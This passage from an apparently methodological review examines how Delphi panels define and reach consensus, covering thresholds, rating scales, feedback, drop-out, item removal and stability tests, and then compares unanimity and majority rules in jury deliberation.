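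Webbe and colleagues took nine definitions of consensus from earlier studies and applied each to both panels' last-round ratings. The table shows the number of outcomes that met each definition, followed by Youden's index, which measures how well those outcomes matched the final set.

| Definition | Gastroschisis | Newborn care |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70% of all members score 7–9, under 15% score 1–3 | 27 (0.62) | 24 (0.88) |
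| The same, but within every group of members | 18 (0.46) | 15 (0.88) |
| Over 70% of every group score 7–9, or 90% of any one group, with under 15% scoring 1–3 | 27 (0.34) | 20 (0.92) |
| Over 60% score 7–9 in three of four groups, including patients or parents | 33 (0.54) | 29 (0.83) |
| Over 75% score 7–9 | 25 (0.51) | 21 (0.91) |
| Over 80% score 6–9 | 39 (0.46) | 44 (0.69) |
| Over 90% score above 7 | 7 (0.32) | 5 (0.42) |
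| Median of 7–9 in every group | 39 (0.60) | 44 (0.69) |
| Mean above 7 in every group | 26 (0.49) | 24 (0.88) |

The newborn-care panel therefore agreed on 5 outcomes or on 44, depending on the definition, although every member's answers were the same.

Youden's index comes from medical testing. Here it is:

J = share of final-set outcomes accepted + share of other outcomes rejected − 1

A definition that matches the final set perfectly scores 1, and one that accepts outcomes at random scores about 0. The best definition for newborn care scored 0.92. It accepted 20 outcomes, including all 12 in the final set, and rejected 94 of the other 102. The strictest definition accepted only five outcomes, all in the final set, and scored 0.42 because it missed the other seven. Accepting eight or nine unwanted outcomes lowers the score only as much as missing one of the 12 final ones. This leniency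 toward long lists may suit a shortlist for a meeting but would not suit a final decision.

No definition was best for both panels, and the one with the highest score for newborn care had the second lowest for gastroschisis. Some of this may be chance, since the gastroschisis set has only eight outcomes, so accepting one more raises the index by 0.125, and the confidence intervals for the best and worst definitions overlap widely. The meetings also considered more than the ratings. Judging by the strictest definition's score for gastroschisis, the meeting left out four of the seven outcomes that over 90% of members had scored above 7.

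The final sets are also an imperfect standard because they favor each project's own definition, which influenced what the project's meeting discussed. The gastroschisis project had used the first definition in the table, which scored highest for that panel. The newborn-care project had used the second, but two others scored higher despite this advantage.

Webbe and colleagues also ranked the outcomes by mean, by median and by the share of members scoring at least 7. The three rankings were very similar, with correlations above 0.9, and none matched the final sets significantly better than the others. For most outcomes, the rankings by mean and by share differed by no more than about 11 places, while the ranking by median could differ from either by about 21. The rankings agreed most closely at the top of the list and the larger gaps were mainly in the middle, so the choice of statistic matters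 more to an organiser who accepts 40 outcomes than to one who accepts 10. The study could not show whether members would have revised their answers differently if they had seen a different statistic between rounds.

### The scale that experts answer on

A definition of agreement also depends on the rating scale. Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, asked patients awaiting a knee replacement at five German hospitals to rate 19 possible goals of the operation, such as less pain or climbing stairs. Each patient rated every goal on three-point, five-point and nine-point scales. The table shows how many goals reached agreement at each of three thresholds among the 87 patients who completed the study.

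| Patients who must choose the top category | Three-point scale | Five-point scale | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| 75% | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| 90% | 4 | 0 | 11 |

The top category covered one point of the three-point scale, one of the five-point scale and three of the nine-point scale, so a smaller part of the five-point scale counted as agreement. The labels also differed. On the three-point scale, patients chose "main goal" for something without which they would consider the operation a failure, while 7 to 9 on the nine-point scale meant only "important".

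Two randomised trials compared shorter and longer rating scales, with opposite results. De Meyer, Kottner and colleagues (2019), in *Delphi procedure in core outcome set development*, had 57 participants rate 58 outcomes for a skin condition caused by incontinence. Participants using a nine-point scale rated 24 outcomes as critical, compared with 13 for those using a three-point scale. Remus, Smith and Wuytack (2021), in *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development*, compared a five-point scale with a nine-point one among 205 people rating outcomes for pelvic girdle pain. After three rounds, the group using the five-point scale had agreed on 24 outcomes, and the group using the nine-point scale on 11.

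The share of the scale that counts as agreement explains part of this. Remus and colleagues counted two of the five points (40%) on one scale and three of the nine (33%) on the other. Lange and colleagues counted only one of five (20%), and in their study the five-point scale produced the least agreement. But this cannot explain De Meyer's result if "critical" meant 7 to 9, as it usually does, because "critical" then took up a third of both the three-point and nine-point scales. Perhaps people who hesitate between "important" and "critical" give a 7 on the nine-point scale, which counts as "critical", whereas the three-point scale has no option for a mild "critical".

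Chance may also have contributed, since each group had fewer than 30 people. *Core Outcome Set in IAD Research (CONSIDER)* reports that 19 of 28 people (68%) in one group of that trial rated health-related quality of life as critical, compared with 25 of 29 (86%) in the other. Under a 70% rule, the first group's result would have changed if one more person in it had rated the outcome critical.

The scale also affects how stable opinions look. The patients in Lange and colleagues' study answered again within two weeks, without learning what anyone else had said. 12% of ratings changed on the three-point scale and 32% on the nine-point scale. But when Lange and colleagues grouped the nine points into three bands, only 9% of ratings moved between bands. An organiser who waits for individual scores to settle might run another round because of changes too small to affect the result.

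### Panel size and conformity

In *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015) used simulated panels to find out what else affects the measures. The simulated experts gave random answers from 1 to 10 in the first round. In the next two rounds, each expert moved towards the average of a nearby cluster of answers. Birko and colleagues varied the size of this move from nothing to the whole distance.

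Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, rose or fell by up to 0.50 depending on how far the simulated experts moved, and the share choosing the most popular answer varied by up to 0.43. These experts had no reasons for their answers, so any agreement they reached came from random starting points and conformity. The interquartile range was much less sensitive to conformity, varying by 8% of its maximum. But it depended heavily on panel size, changing by about 3.6 points on the ten-point scale as panels grew from 6 experts to 50. A limit of 2 points may therefore be much harder for some panels to meet than for others. Real experts rarely start from random answers, so these effects may differ in size in real panels.

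### Agreement to leave something out

Organisers also need to decide what to report when an item misses the threshold. Suppose that in every group on a panel, 45% of members score an outcome 7 to 9, 40% score it 4 to 6, and 15% score it 1 to 3. Organisers following *Standardised outcomes in nephrology*, a protocol for a core outcome set in kidney dialysis, would report "no consensus", because exclusion requires at least 70% to score the outcome 1 to 3. The diabetes protocol *Selecting Core Outcomes for Randomised Effectiveness trials In Type 2 Diabetes (SCORE-IT)* has the same rule for including an outcome, but it counts half or fewer of each group scoring 7 to 9 as a consensus to exclude, so organisers following it would report that this divided panel had agreed to leave the outcome out.

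How a study counts the middle of the scale can also change what a panel is said to have agreed on. *Medicine authentication technology as a counterfeit medicine-detection tool* counted answers of 1 to 3 on a five-point scale as "important" and answers of 3 to 5 as "not important", with 80% needed for agreement. If everyone had chosen 3, the panel would have met both thresholds. The researchers also required a median below 2.5 for "important", so a unanimous 3 would apparently have counted as agreement that the suggestion was not important.

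### Fixing the definition in advance

The usual remedy is to choose a definition before seeing the answers. Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018) warn in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining* that researchers who have not registered a plan can search their data for consensus and report it selectively. With the newborn-care ratings, an organiser could have reported consensus on 5 outcomes, 44, or several numbers in between, and cited a published precedent for each.

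A definition fixed in advance rules that out, provided that the researchers keep to it and readers can check. In their article on the pelvic pain trial, Remus and colleagues describe a rule set in advance, under which at least 70% had to rate an outcome as important in three of five groups, including patients. The published plan, *Protocol for the development of a core outcome set*, instead required 70% of all participants to rate the outcome as important in the last round, with fewer than 15% rating it as unimportant. The researchers may have had a good reason for the change, and may have made it before seeing any answers, but someone who read only the article would not know that the rule had changed.

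A definition of agreement can be poor even when researchers follow it exactly. Kirkham, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Core Outcome Set-STAndards for Development*, used a Delphi survey to choose minimum standards for developing core outcome sets, and required 70% of each group to score a standard 7 to 9. Setting that threshold beforehand protected the result from later adjustment, but did not justify choosing 70% over 65% or 80%. *A core outcome set for the wellbeing of healthcare professionals* set its threshold at 85% and cited common practice, although most health studies use 70% to 80%. Its better reason was that the threshold should keep the early list inclusive while still separating priorities from the rest.

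A good threshold depends on how the result will be used. Webbe and colleagues note that if a meeting will review the list, a strict definition may remove essential outcomes before anyone can discuss them, while a loose one may leave too little time to discuss each one. De Meyer and colleagues suggest a nine-point scale for preparing such a meeting and a three-point scale for the final decision. Lange and colleagues ask why researchers use nine points when the eventual answer is yes or no. For knee surgery, they preferred the three-point scale because "main goal" already had a clinical meaning and needed no conversion.

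Organisers who are unsure of their threshold can publish the full spread of answers for each item, so that readers can try other definitions of agreement. Schiavetti, Villani and colleagues (2026), in *Italian consensus on pediatric myopia*, show how a panel can lose that information. They set their thresholds in advance, requiring 80% agreement on yes-or-no questions but only 70% on a single category for rating scales, because ratings usually spread out more. They then merged related items that had reached different levels of agreement into single statements, so they could no longer report the level of agreement for each of the 53 statements they published. All 37 experts approved every statement at the end, but Schiavetti and colleagues had asked them only to confirm that the wording was clear.

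## What repeated rounds do to a Delphi panel

Besides defining what counts as agreement in a round, organisers have to decide how many rounds to run, and most do so with little evidence about what another round would change. In the health studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, researchers ran three rounds in 54% of cases and two in 36%. A set number of rounds was the most common stopping rule, and nearly half the articles did not make their rule clear. Schifano and Niederberger knew of no study of how the stopping rule or the number of rounds affects members' judgements or the final result.

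Such a study would have to randomly assign similar panels to different stopping rules and compare their conclusions. Until someone runs one, the evidence is indirect and comes from research on what happens between rounds, when members see how others answered, some members leave, and organisers remove items.

### How members respond to the group's answers

In 93% of the health studies, researchers showed members a summary of the group's answers before asking them again. Members learn from one another through this feedback, but it can also produce conformity, because members who see only a percentage know what the majority thinks without seeing any reason to agree.

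In *Consensus in the Delphi method* (2021), Barrios, Guilera and colleagues analysed five Delphi studies in which 628 mental health experts completed all three rounds. The experts judged whether each category in a series was relevant, and in round 3 they were shown what percentage of the panel had said yes. When that figure was 75% or more, opinion moved further towards the group. When it was lower, opinion tended to move against the group, and agreement fell.

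Simple conformity does not predict this, since a 65% majority should also attract people, though less strongly. According to Schifano and Niederberger, Barrios and colleagues suspected that some experts were voting tactically once they knew how much agreement there was. Alternatively, further thought may confirm the clear cases, which are probably the categories most experts already accept, and raise doubts about the rest, whatever percentages the experts see. The comparison is between categories with different levels of support, so it can't separate these two explanations. Random fluctuation is an unlikely explanation because it would tend to lower high figures and raise low ones.

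Whatever the cause, this pattern can change which items pass. With a 70% threshold, an item at 72% passes if the panel stops now but may fail after another round.

Randomised trials give a cleaner test of feedback, and their results are mixed. In *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) ran trials in three panels of patients and health professionals choosing what to measure or explain in bowel cancer surgery, breast reconstruction and oesophageal cancer surgery. Before round 2, half the members saw scores from their own group only, and the other half saw patients' and professionals' scores separately. The type of feedback barely affected how many ratings people changed or how far they moved them. But when Brookes and colleagues applied the same threshold for keeping an item to both halves' ratings,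 the halves reached different decisions on 3% to 22% of the items.

Some of the changes look like conformity. In the bowel cancer trial, patients initially rated "passing blood" 7 out of 9 on average, and professionals rated it 5. In round 2, 79% of the patients who had seen only patients' scores rated it essential, compared with 55% of those who had also seen the professionals' scores. Other changes went away from the professionals' view. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed higher than patients did, yet patients who saw the professionals' scores were less likely to rate it essential (56%) than patients who did not (74%).

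Chance may account for much of this. *Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development* (Chalmers, Coulman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that also split a panel at random. In round 1, when everyone had the same questionnaire and no feedback, the two halves disagreed about 11% of the items. Most of the groups that Brookes and colleagues compared were of similar size or smaller, so disagreement over 3% to 22% of items is not strong evidence that feedback changed the outcome.

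Their more consistent finding was that patients and professionals agreed with each other on more items after seeing both sets of scores. The increase was 9 to 13 percentage points in all three trials. However, Schifano and Niederberger report that MacLennan and colleagues could not confirm the effects in another randomised Delphi with different kinds of feedback.

Researchers have also varied what else members see. Brookes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Meijering and Tobi gave some experts only the reasons for other people's answers, and gave others summary statistics as well. Opinions changed by similar amounts in both groups, but the experts who saw only reasons ended with less agreement. This is consistent with the idea that numbers give people a common point to move towards. Schifano and Niederberger summarise an experiment on urban sustainability in which Meijering and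 Tobi found that experts changed their answers less often when they could see their previous ones, but detected no effect on the final consensus.

In a trial by Chalmers and colleagues, agreement grew between rounds even though the extra feedback being tested had little effect. Surgeons, dietitians and other professionals rated 97 items for an international register of weight-loss surgery. Before round 2, all of them saw median scores, and half also saw a list of the five top-rated items in each section. The share of members giving those top items a high score rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points without the list and 3.2 with it. But the number of items that met the 70% threshold rose in both groups, from 58 to 70 in one and from 53 to 66 in the other. The analysis included only people who took part in both rounds, so drop-out between rounds cannot explain the increase.

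Feedback may explain this result. In the group without the list, 13 items passed for the first time in round 2, and over half the group had already scored each of them 7 or higher. The median that members saw was therefore probably already in the top band, so anyone who moved towards it helped the item pass. In this way, feedback can turn a bare majority into a consensus. Chalmers and colleagues suggest that members may have tried so hard to agree that they lost sight of their task of picking out the essential items. Members may also have changed their scores on reflection, but the trial had no group without feedback to show how much this contributed.

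Panel members sometimes move towards the group for reasons other than conformity. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change*, a study of three Delphi surveys on cancer, invited members to explain any change that took a score across an importance threshold. A main reason they gave was that they had put themselves in someone else's place, which is what organisers hope feedback will encourage. However, members who had simply followed the majority might be reluctant to say so.

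### Whether later rounds are more accurate

Researchers at RAND, the American research organisation where the Delphi method began, ran early tests of it on questions whose answers they could check. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* reports that accuracy increased over the rounds and that opinions usually converged markedly, mostly between the first and second rounds. This suggests that a third round adds less agreement than a second.

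Panel members can become more accurate without improving the group's answer. Suppose five experts estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and answer 60, 80, 90, 100 and 120. The median is 90. If everyone then moves halfway to the median, the answers become 75, 85, 90, 95 and 105. The range has halved and the average expert's error has fallen from 18 to 12, but the median is still 90. An organiser deciding whether to run another round needs to know how much it would improve the group's answer, because that is what the panel will publish.

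Five years after RAND published Dalkey's main report on the experiments, it published Sackman's far less favourable *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and urged researchers to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires unless experiments could establish Delphi's principles.

Neither conclusion applies easily to panels that set priorities, which have no correct answer to check against. Their organisers can observe convergence, but they can't use the RAND results to infer that the later list is better.

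### Members who leave

In 83% of the health studies, the last round had the same number of members as the first or fewer, and in those studies the final panel was on average 19% smaller. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* (Shang, 2023) cites drop-out rates from 0% to 92%.

Drop-out can create agreement without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 20 of 30 experts support a recommendation, which gives 67% agreement and misses a 70% threshold. Six experts leave before the next round, and the rest repeat their answers. If all six were non-supporters, agreement rises to 83% and the recommendation passes.

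| Who leaves | Remaining supporters and opponents | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 supporters, 2 opponents | 16 and 8 | 67% |
| 3 supporters, 3 opponents | 17 and 7 | 71% |
| 6 opponents | 20 and 4 | 83% |

The recommendation passes even when equal numbers leave from each side, because three people are a larger share of the ten opponents than of the 20 supporters. In general, if A is the original level of agreement, s is the share of supporters who stay and o is the share of opponents who stay, the new level is:

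A′ = As / (As + (1 − A)o)

Agreement rises whenever s is greater than o. In the second row, 85% of supporters and 70% of opponents stayed.

Brookes and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people with minority opinions are more likely to drop out, and Shang warns that their departure can create a false sense of consensus. But Schifano and Niederberger found that researchers rarely discussed why panel members had left.

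Organisers can check for the problem by recalculating agreement in the earlier rounds among only those who stayed to the end. In the second row of the example, the 24 who stayed already had 71% agreement in the first round, so the entire gain came from departures. Barber, Bernhardt and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check in *Developing core indicators for identifying people at risk of delayed heart failure*. Their panel shrank from 45 patients and clinicians to 41 and then 34, and an analysis of the 34 alone kept the same items as the full analysis. That is reassuring about this panel, although only four people had left before the round that decided which items met the threshold.

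A small study from 2007 shows how two absences can produce a temporary consensus. In *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, Holey and colleagues asked 12 health care students about eight statements on teamwork. Two students missed round 2 and returned for round 3. This is what happened to the third statement:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who answered | 12 | 10 | 12 |
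| Students who agreed | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reported agreement | 58% | 70% | 59% |

The number of students who agreed never changed. Two students were absent in round 2, and when they came back they disagreed with the statement, so the percentage in agreement fell again. An organiser with a 70% threshold who stopped after round 2 would have reported a consensus only because those two were absent.

The correction was possible only because Holey and colleagues had answers from both students in round 3. Organisers often invite only people who completed the previous round. That policy would have excluded the two students, and if the others had answered as they did, agreement would have stayed at 70%. In an experiment described by Schifano and Niederberger, Boel and colleagues got a 61% response rate when they invited everyone to every round, compared with 46% when they invited only previous respondents.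 They therefore recommend inviting the whole panel each time. This gives dissenters who miss a round a chance to be counted in the next one, though a higher response rate doesn't prove that a panel's conclusions will change.

### Items that leave the list

Organisers also decide whether an item that has met the threshold stays on the questionnaire. Davies, Vrijens and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline for the Measurement, Analysis and Reporting of Medication Adherence*, accepted an item if at least 70% of the panel rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in any round. In round 1, 49 people rated 29 items, of which 28 passed. In round 2, Davies and colleagues instead asked whether each item was essential or only desirable and whether its wording was right, and just 27 people answered.

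The panel's agreement that the items were relevant therefore rests on one round, in which nobody had seen anyone else's ratings. This protects the result from conformity and from drop-out between rounds. But members never reconsidered an item's relevance after seeing the others' views, and allowing them to do so is the main reason to run a Delphi instead of a single survey.

By contrast, Barrett, Begg and colleagues (2025), in *Effective components of integrated motivational interviewing and cognitive behavioural therapy*, decided beforehand to accept nothing until panel members had seen the group's answers and rated everything again. In round 1, the panel rated 60 components of a therapy that helps people change habits such as smoking. Although 21 components reached the 80% threshold, the researchers accepted none of them at that stage. In round 2, they accepted 23 of 63 components. The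 panel rated the remaining 40 once more, and three passed.

From round 2 onwards, a component could enter the accepted list but not leave it. One of the 23 accepted components, a technique called reframing, had the support of 23 of the 28 members, the smallest number that reaches 80%. One member changing their mind would have put it below the threshold, but members could not change their votes on it in round 3. The shrinking panel also made it easier for the remaining components to pass. A component with 22 supporters would have failed in round 2, when the panel had 28 members (79%), but passed in round 3, when it had 25 (88%).

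Removing accepted items from later rounds can lengthen the final list even if the panel as a whole is no more favourable than before. Suppose a panel rates 32 items and 16 meet the threshold. Between rounds, opinions shift so that a quarter of the items above the threshold would fall below it and a quarter of those below would rise above it. If the panel re-rates all 32 items, 16 still meet the threshold. If it re-rates only the 16 items not yet accepted, four more join the list, which grows to 20.

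| Items accepted after | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members re-rate every item | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Organisers remove items once they pass | 16 | 20 | 23 |

When members re-rate every item, four accepted items fall below the threshold each round and four others rise above it, so the number accepted stays at 16. When organisers remove items once they are accepted, the four that would have fallen are not re-rated, so the number accepted can only rise. This is a version of the repeated-looks problem described earlier, applied to each item separately.

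Real panels may lose fewer items than this. Chalmers and colleagues had members re-rate all 97 items. In the group without the top-five list, 13 items rose above the threshold and only one fell below it, from 70.2% to 69.6%. If accepted items had been left out of the re-rating, the final list would have had 71 items instead of 70. The effect should be larger when many items sit close to the threshold and opinions move in both directions.

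Some organisers revise the items that fail, which gives those items a further advantage. In *Management of Mild to Moderate Pain from Triage to Discharge*, an Italian panel accepted statements that reached 66% in the first vote, and the organisers rewrote the others in response to comments before the next vote. Rewriting can fix an unclear statement, but if only failed statements are voted on again, further rounds can only add to the list of recommendations.

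Removing weak items early has the opposite effect, because a dropped item cannot return. In the bowel cancer trial, Brookes and colleagues dropped 47 of 93 items after round 1 because neither patients nor professionals had supported them strongly enough. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* (McCabe, O'Donald and colleagues, 2026) accepted statements with at least 85% agreement in the first round of ratings, asked again only about the seven that had between 70% and 85%, and reported the rest as areas where experts differed.

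Removing items shortens the questionnaire, and long questionnaires tire members, who may then leave or answer carelessly. But Schifano and Niederberger note that researchers cannot check whether opinion on an item is stable once they have removed it. One compromise is to have members confirm each accepted item once before removing it.

### Testing whether opinions have settled

Researchers who want to stop a Delphi panel once its answers are stable must check whether answers changed between rounds. They commonly compare the spread of answers, calculate a kappa coefficient or use McNemar's test. These methods can give different results for the same panel because they measure different kinds of change.

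The spread of answers is the easiest measure to compare across rounds. In the study by Holey and colleagues, students ranked eight statements by importance, and the standard deviation of the ranks for the first statement fell from 1.78 to 1.03 and then 0.60. The rankings were converging but not yet stable, since a falling spread means that people are still changing their answers. Even a constant spread doesn't prove stability, because two members can swap positions without changing it.

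Kappa, used in the previous section to compare different experts, can also compare each person's answers from one round to the next. A value of 1 means everyone gave the same answer twice, and 0 means answers matched no more often than chance would predict. Holey and colleagues used a weighted version, in which large changes count for more than small ones, and concluded that rising kappa values showed growing stability. For the first statement, kappa rose from 0.64 between rounds 1 and 2 to 0.84 between rounds 2 and 3. But it rose for only five of the eight statements and fell for the other three. With 12 students, a few changed answers could account for much of these shifts in kappa.

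The group ranked the seventh statement most important in every round, yet its kappa between the first two rounds was 0.31, the lowest in the study. Holey and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of ranks was responsible, since kappa can be low when most answers are similar. A stopping rule that required a high kappa might therefore keep a panel going because of the item it agreed on most.

McNemar's test applies to yes-or-no answers. It leaves out everyone who gave the same answer twice and compares the number who switched from no to yes with the number who switched from yes to no. If neither direction is more likely, the two numbers should be similar, and a very uneven split gives a small p-value. *Identification of threshold concepts in the undergraduate orthodontics curriculum* treated a p-value above 0.05 as proof that answers were stable. Barber and colleagues used almost the same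 rule.

A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test did not detect a change, which is weak evidence of stability when the panel is small. Suppose agreement in a panel of 20 rises from 10 members to 15 because five people switch from no to yes and nobody switches back. The exact form of the test, which suits small numbers, gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. The usual rule would count this panel as stable even though agreement has risen from 50% to 75%. If the panel had 40 members and ten switched from no to yes, the percentages would be the same, but the p-value would be about 0.002 and the organiser would have to continue.

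Drop-out therefore makes this test easier to pass. The orthodontics panel shrank from 41 members to 38 and then 35, and each loss reduced the test's ability to detect a change. The test also needs two answers from each person, so it excludes anyone who left. A panel could lose most of its dissenters between rounds and still pass, as long as the remaining members repeated their answers.

Even in a large panel, McNemar's test can miss many changes of answer. Suppose 20 of 40 members say yes in one round. Before the next, ten of them switch to no and ten others switch to yes. Half the panel has changed its mind, but the switches balance, so the p-value is 1. Kappa for the same answers is 0, the value expected if people had answered at random. Kappa is the better guide here for an organiser who wants to know whether members are still changing their minds.

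A better approach would be to decide in advance how much change is too small to matter, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Small panels will often fail this test too. Even if none of 35 members changes an answer, a switching rate of about 8% among similar experts cannot be excluded at the usual 95% confidence level. If the organiser cares only about the opinions of these 35 people, no significance test is needed, and the organiser can report how many switched in each direction and how many left.

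Answers may also be stable without reflecting settled opinions, since tired members who repeat their old answers will pass any of these tests. In the orthodontics study, members tended to stick to their initial responses and were reluctant to consider the same questions again, which the researchers attributed partly to fatigue.

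## Juries: how many votes are needed and what follows a deadlock

Unlike a Delphi organiser, a jury cannot choose its definition of agreement. The law sets the number of votes needed before the trial, along with what happens if the jury falls short. This number varies between jurisdictions, which allows comparison, but its effect is hard to isolate because most juries lean one way from their first vote and the side that is ahead usually wins under any rule.

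In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel used interviews with jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct how each jury had split on its first ballot. The side with the majority on that ballot got its verdict more than 90% of the time. In *Jury Decision Making* (2001), Devine, Clayton and colleagues reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries and found the same pattern about 90% of the time, in both courts and laboratories.

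### What the first ballot leaves open

If the leading side wins nine times out of ten, the number of votes required can change the result in only a few cases. Pooled results from many studies, compiled by Devine and colleagues, suggest which cases those are. The table covers twelve-person juries, both real and mock (volunteers judging a simulated trial).

| Jurors favouring guilty–not guilty at the start | Juries | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
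|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–0 | 86 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 11–1 | 25 | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| 10–2 | 17 | 65% | 0% | 35% |
| 9–3 | 27 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| 8–4 | 17 | 29% | 18% | 53% |
| 7–5 | 24 | 8% | 21% | 71% |
| 6–6 | 38 | 24% | 39% | 37% |
| 5–7 | 21 | 5% | 67% | 29% |
| 4–8 | 19 | 0% | 68% | 32% |
| 3–9, 2–10 or 1–11 | 39 | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| 0–12 | 35 | 3% | 97% | 0% |

Of the 196 juries that started with a majority for guilty, 136 convicted, 52 hung and only 8 acquitted. Whether a jury hangs depends directly on how many votes it needs for a verdict. Nine jurors who favour conviction can convict at once if the law requires eight votes, but they have to persuade the other three if it requires twelve. Most of the juries that started at 9–3 hung.

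The percentages combine studies that required different numbers of votes and allowed different amounts of time, so they don't describe any single rule. Several rows also contain fewer than 20 juries. Still, majorities for acquittal clearly won more often than majorities for conviction. MacCoun and Kerr's earlier analysis of 12 studies found that two-thirds majorities won 94% of the time when they favoured acquittal and 67% when they favoured conviction. One likely reason is the standard of proof, since a juror who favours acquittal needs only to raise a reasonable doubt.

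This leniency may be weaker in real trials. Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, analysed questionnaires from 3,497 jurors in felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Juries convicted 89% of the time when a substantial majority, such as eight of twelve, favoured conviction on the first vote, and acquitted 87% of the time when a similar majority favoured acquittal. Of the juries closely split on the first vote, 80% still reached a verdict.

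Deliberation still matters. Juries often talk for some time before they first vote. In Waters and Hans's data, a fifth of the jurors did not lean either way until deliberation began, and about a quarter changed their minds during it. An early majority can also predict the verdict without causing it, because strong evidence will persuade most jurors quickly and the others later.

### What changes when fewer votes are enough

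Devine and colleagues found eleven studies of juries that could reach a verdict without unanimity, usually with two thirds or five sixths of the votes. These juries tended to finish sooner, take fewer polls and hang less often. Devine and colleagues judged these effects to be small but real, and probably limited to trials with fairly even evidence.

In 1975, Davis and colleagues put 720 students on mock juries that needed either unanimity or two thirds of the votes to reach a verdict. The rule had no significant effect on verdicts, although juries that needed unanimity deliberated for longer. But Devine and colleagues point out that the verdicts hardly varied. If nearly every jury reaches the same verdict, an experiment cannot detect a rule's effect on cases where the evidence is more evenly balanced.

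Devine and colleagues report that juries tend to stop deliberating once they have the required number of votes. In *Inside the Jury*, Hastie, Penrod and Pennington (1983) compared twelve-person mock juries that needed twelve, ten or eight votes. Jurors spoke about equally often under all three rules, but deliberations were shorter when ten or eight votes were enough, so these juries had many more members who barely contributed. A lower threshold can therefore end the discussion before quieter members have said much.

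In *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2006) observed something similar in recordings of 50 real civil juries in Arizona, where six votes out of eight are enough for a verdict. Jurors knew how many votes they needed, and some majorities paid little attention to dissenters whose votes they didn't need.

The largest British experiment is the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*. Its 64 mock juries, of 12 or 15 people, watched a video of a rape trial or an assault trial and had up to 90 minutes to deliberate. The researchers made the evidence finely balanced. Half the juries needed a simple majority. The other half were asked for unanimity, but their verdicts were accepted with 10 votes out of 12 or 13 out of 15, so the experiment tested near-unanimity. Half the juries could also choose "not proven", a form of acquittal that Scotland then had, which the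 table counts with "not guilty".

| | Simple majority | Near-unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Juries that convicted | 6 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Juries that acquitted | 26 of 32 | 24 of 32 |
| Juries that hung | 0 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| Jurors favouring guilty before deliberation | 32% | 33% |
| Jurors favouring guilty afterwards | 32% | 20% |
| Average deliberation | 37 minutes | 54 minutes |

The gap between six convictions and one is not statistically significant. If the rule had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

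The starting positions of the near-unanimity juries are more informative. Of the 25 that began with a majority for acquittal, 24 acquitted and one hung. Of the six that began with a majority for conviction, one convicted and five hung. As in the pooled American results, the demanding rule mostly stopped majorities for conviction from convicting, and rarely led those juries to acquit.

Individual jurors' opinions did differ significantly. Support for a guilty verdict held steady under simple majority but fell by 13 percentage points under near-unanimity, mostly because jurors in the minority joined the majority, which usually favoured acquittal. The Scottish Government questions whether these jurors were convinced or changed sides so that their jury could finish. The larger sample of 863 jurors makes such a shift easier to detect, but it provides less information than 863 people deciding separately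 would, because jurors on the same jury influence one another.

The longer deliberations did not cover noticeably more evidence. In its chapter on how juries deliberate, *Scottish jury research* counted the pieces of evidence that each jury discussed and found no significant difference between the rules. Juries that needed near-unanimity also did not correct more legal misunderstandings. The ten juries that deliberated longest, all for at least 70 minutes, followed no clear pattern. Some were disorganised, some had two entrenched sides, and in others jurors gradually changed their minds.

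Counting the topics a jury discusses measures breadth and would miss a more careful discussion of the same evidence. Devine and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which juries that needed unanimity disagreed more and shared more information. Among the Scottish jurors, 10% of those under simple majority felt unable to say as much as they wanted, compared with 5% under near-unanimity. Those under simple majority also thought they had less influence on the verdict.

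Brunell, Dave and Morgan (2007), in *Time to Deliberate*, analysed 1,159 trials held in Portland, Oregon, between 1973 and 1976, when ten votes out of twelve were enough for most verdicts. Juries with split verdicts took longer than unanimous ones. This doesn't contradict the experiments, where requiring unanimity made deliberation longer, because the Oregon juries all worked under the same law and those that agreed from the start could finish quickly. The comparison doesn't show how long the divided juries would have taken if they had needed all twelve votes.

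### Unanimous votes and private belief

Jurors can vote for a unanimous verdict without believing it. To measure this, Waters and Hans used a question asking jurors what their verdict would have been as a "one-person jury". All four courts in the study required unanimous verdicts in felony trials.

*A Jury of One* found that 351 of 3,497 jurors, or about 10%, disagreed with their jury's outcome. 38% of juries had at least one such juror, and other ways of handling trials with several charges raise that figure to as much as 54%. These percentages are shares of juries, not of jurors, so they don't support the abstract's claim that over a third of jurors would have voted against their jury's decision.

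The smaller figure is still substantial. Of the 351 dissenters, 82 held out and hung the jury. The other 269, about three quarters, went along with the majority, so their private disagreement did not show in the final vote. Those who went along were usually alone or had one ally, while half the hung juries had at least three dissenters.

Jurors in the minority were more likely to hold out if they privately favoured acquittal than if they favoured conviction. Of the 167 who disagreed with a majority for conviction, 35% hung the jury, compared with 12.5% of the 184 who disagreed with a majority for acquittal. A unanimity requirement may therefore protect defendants partly because of this difference.

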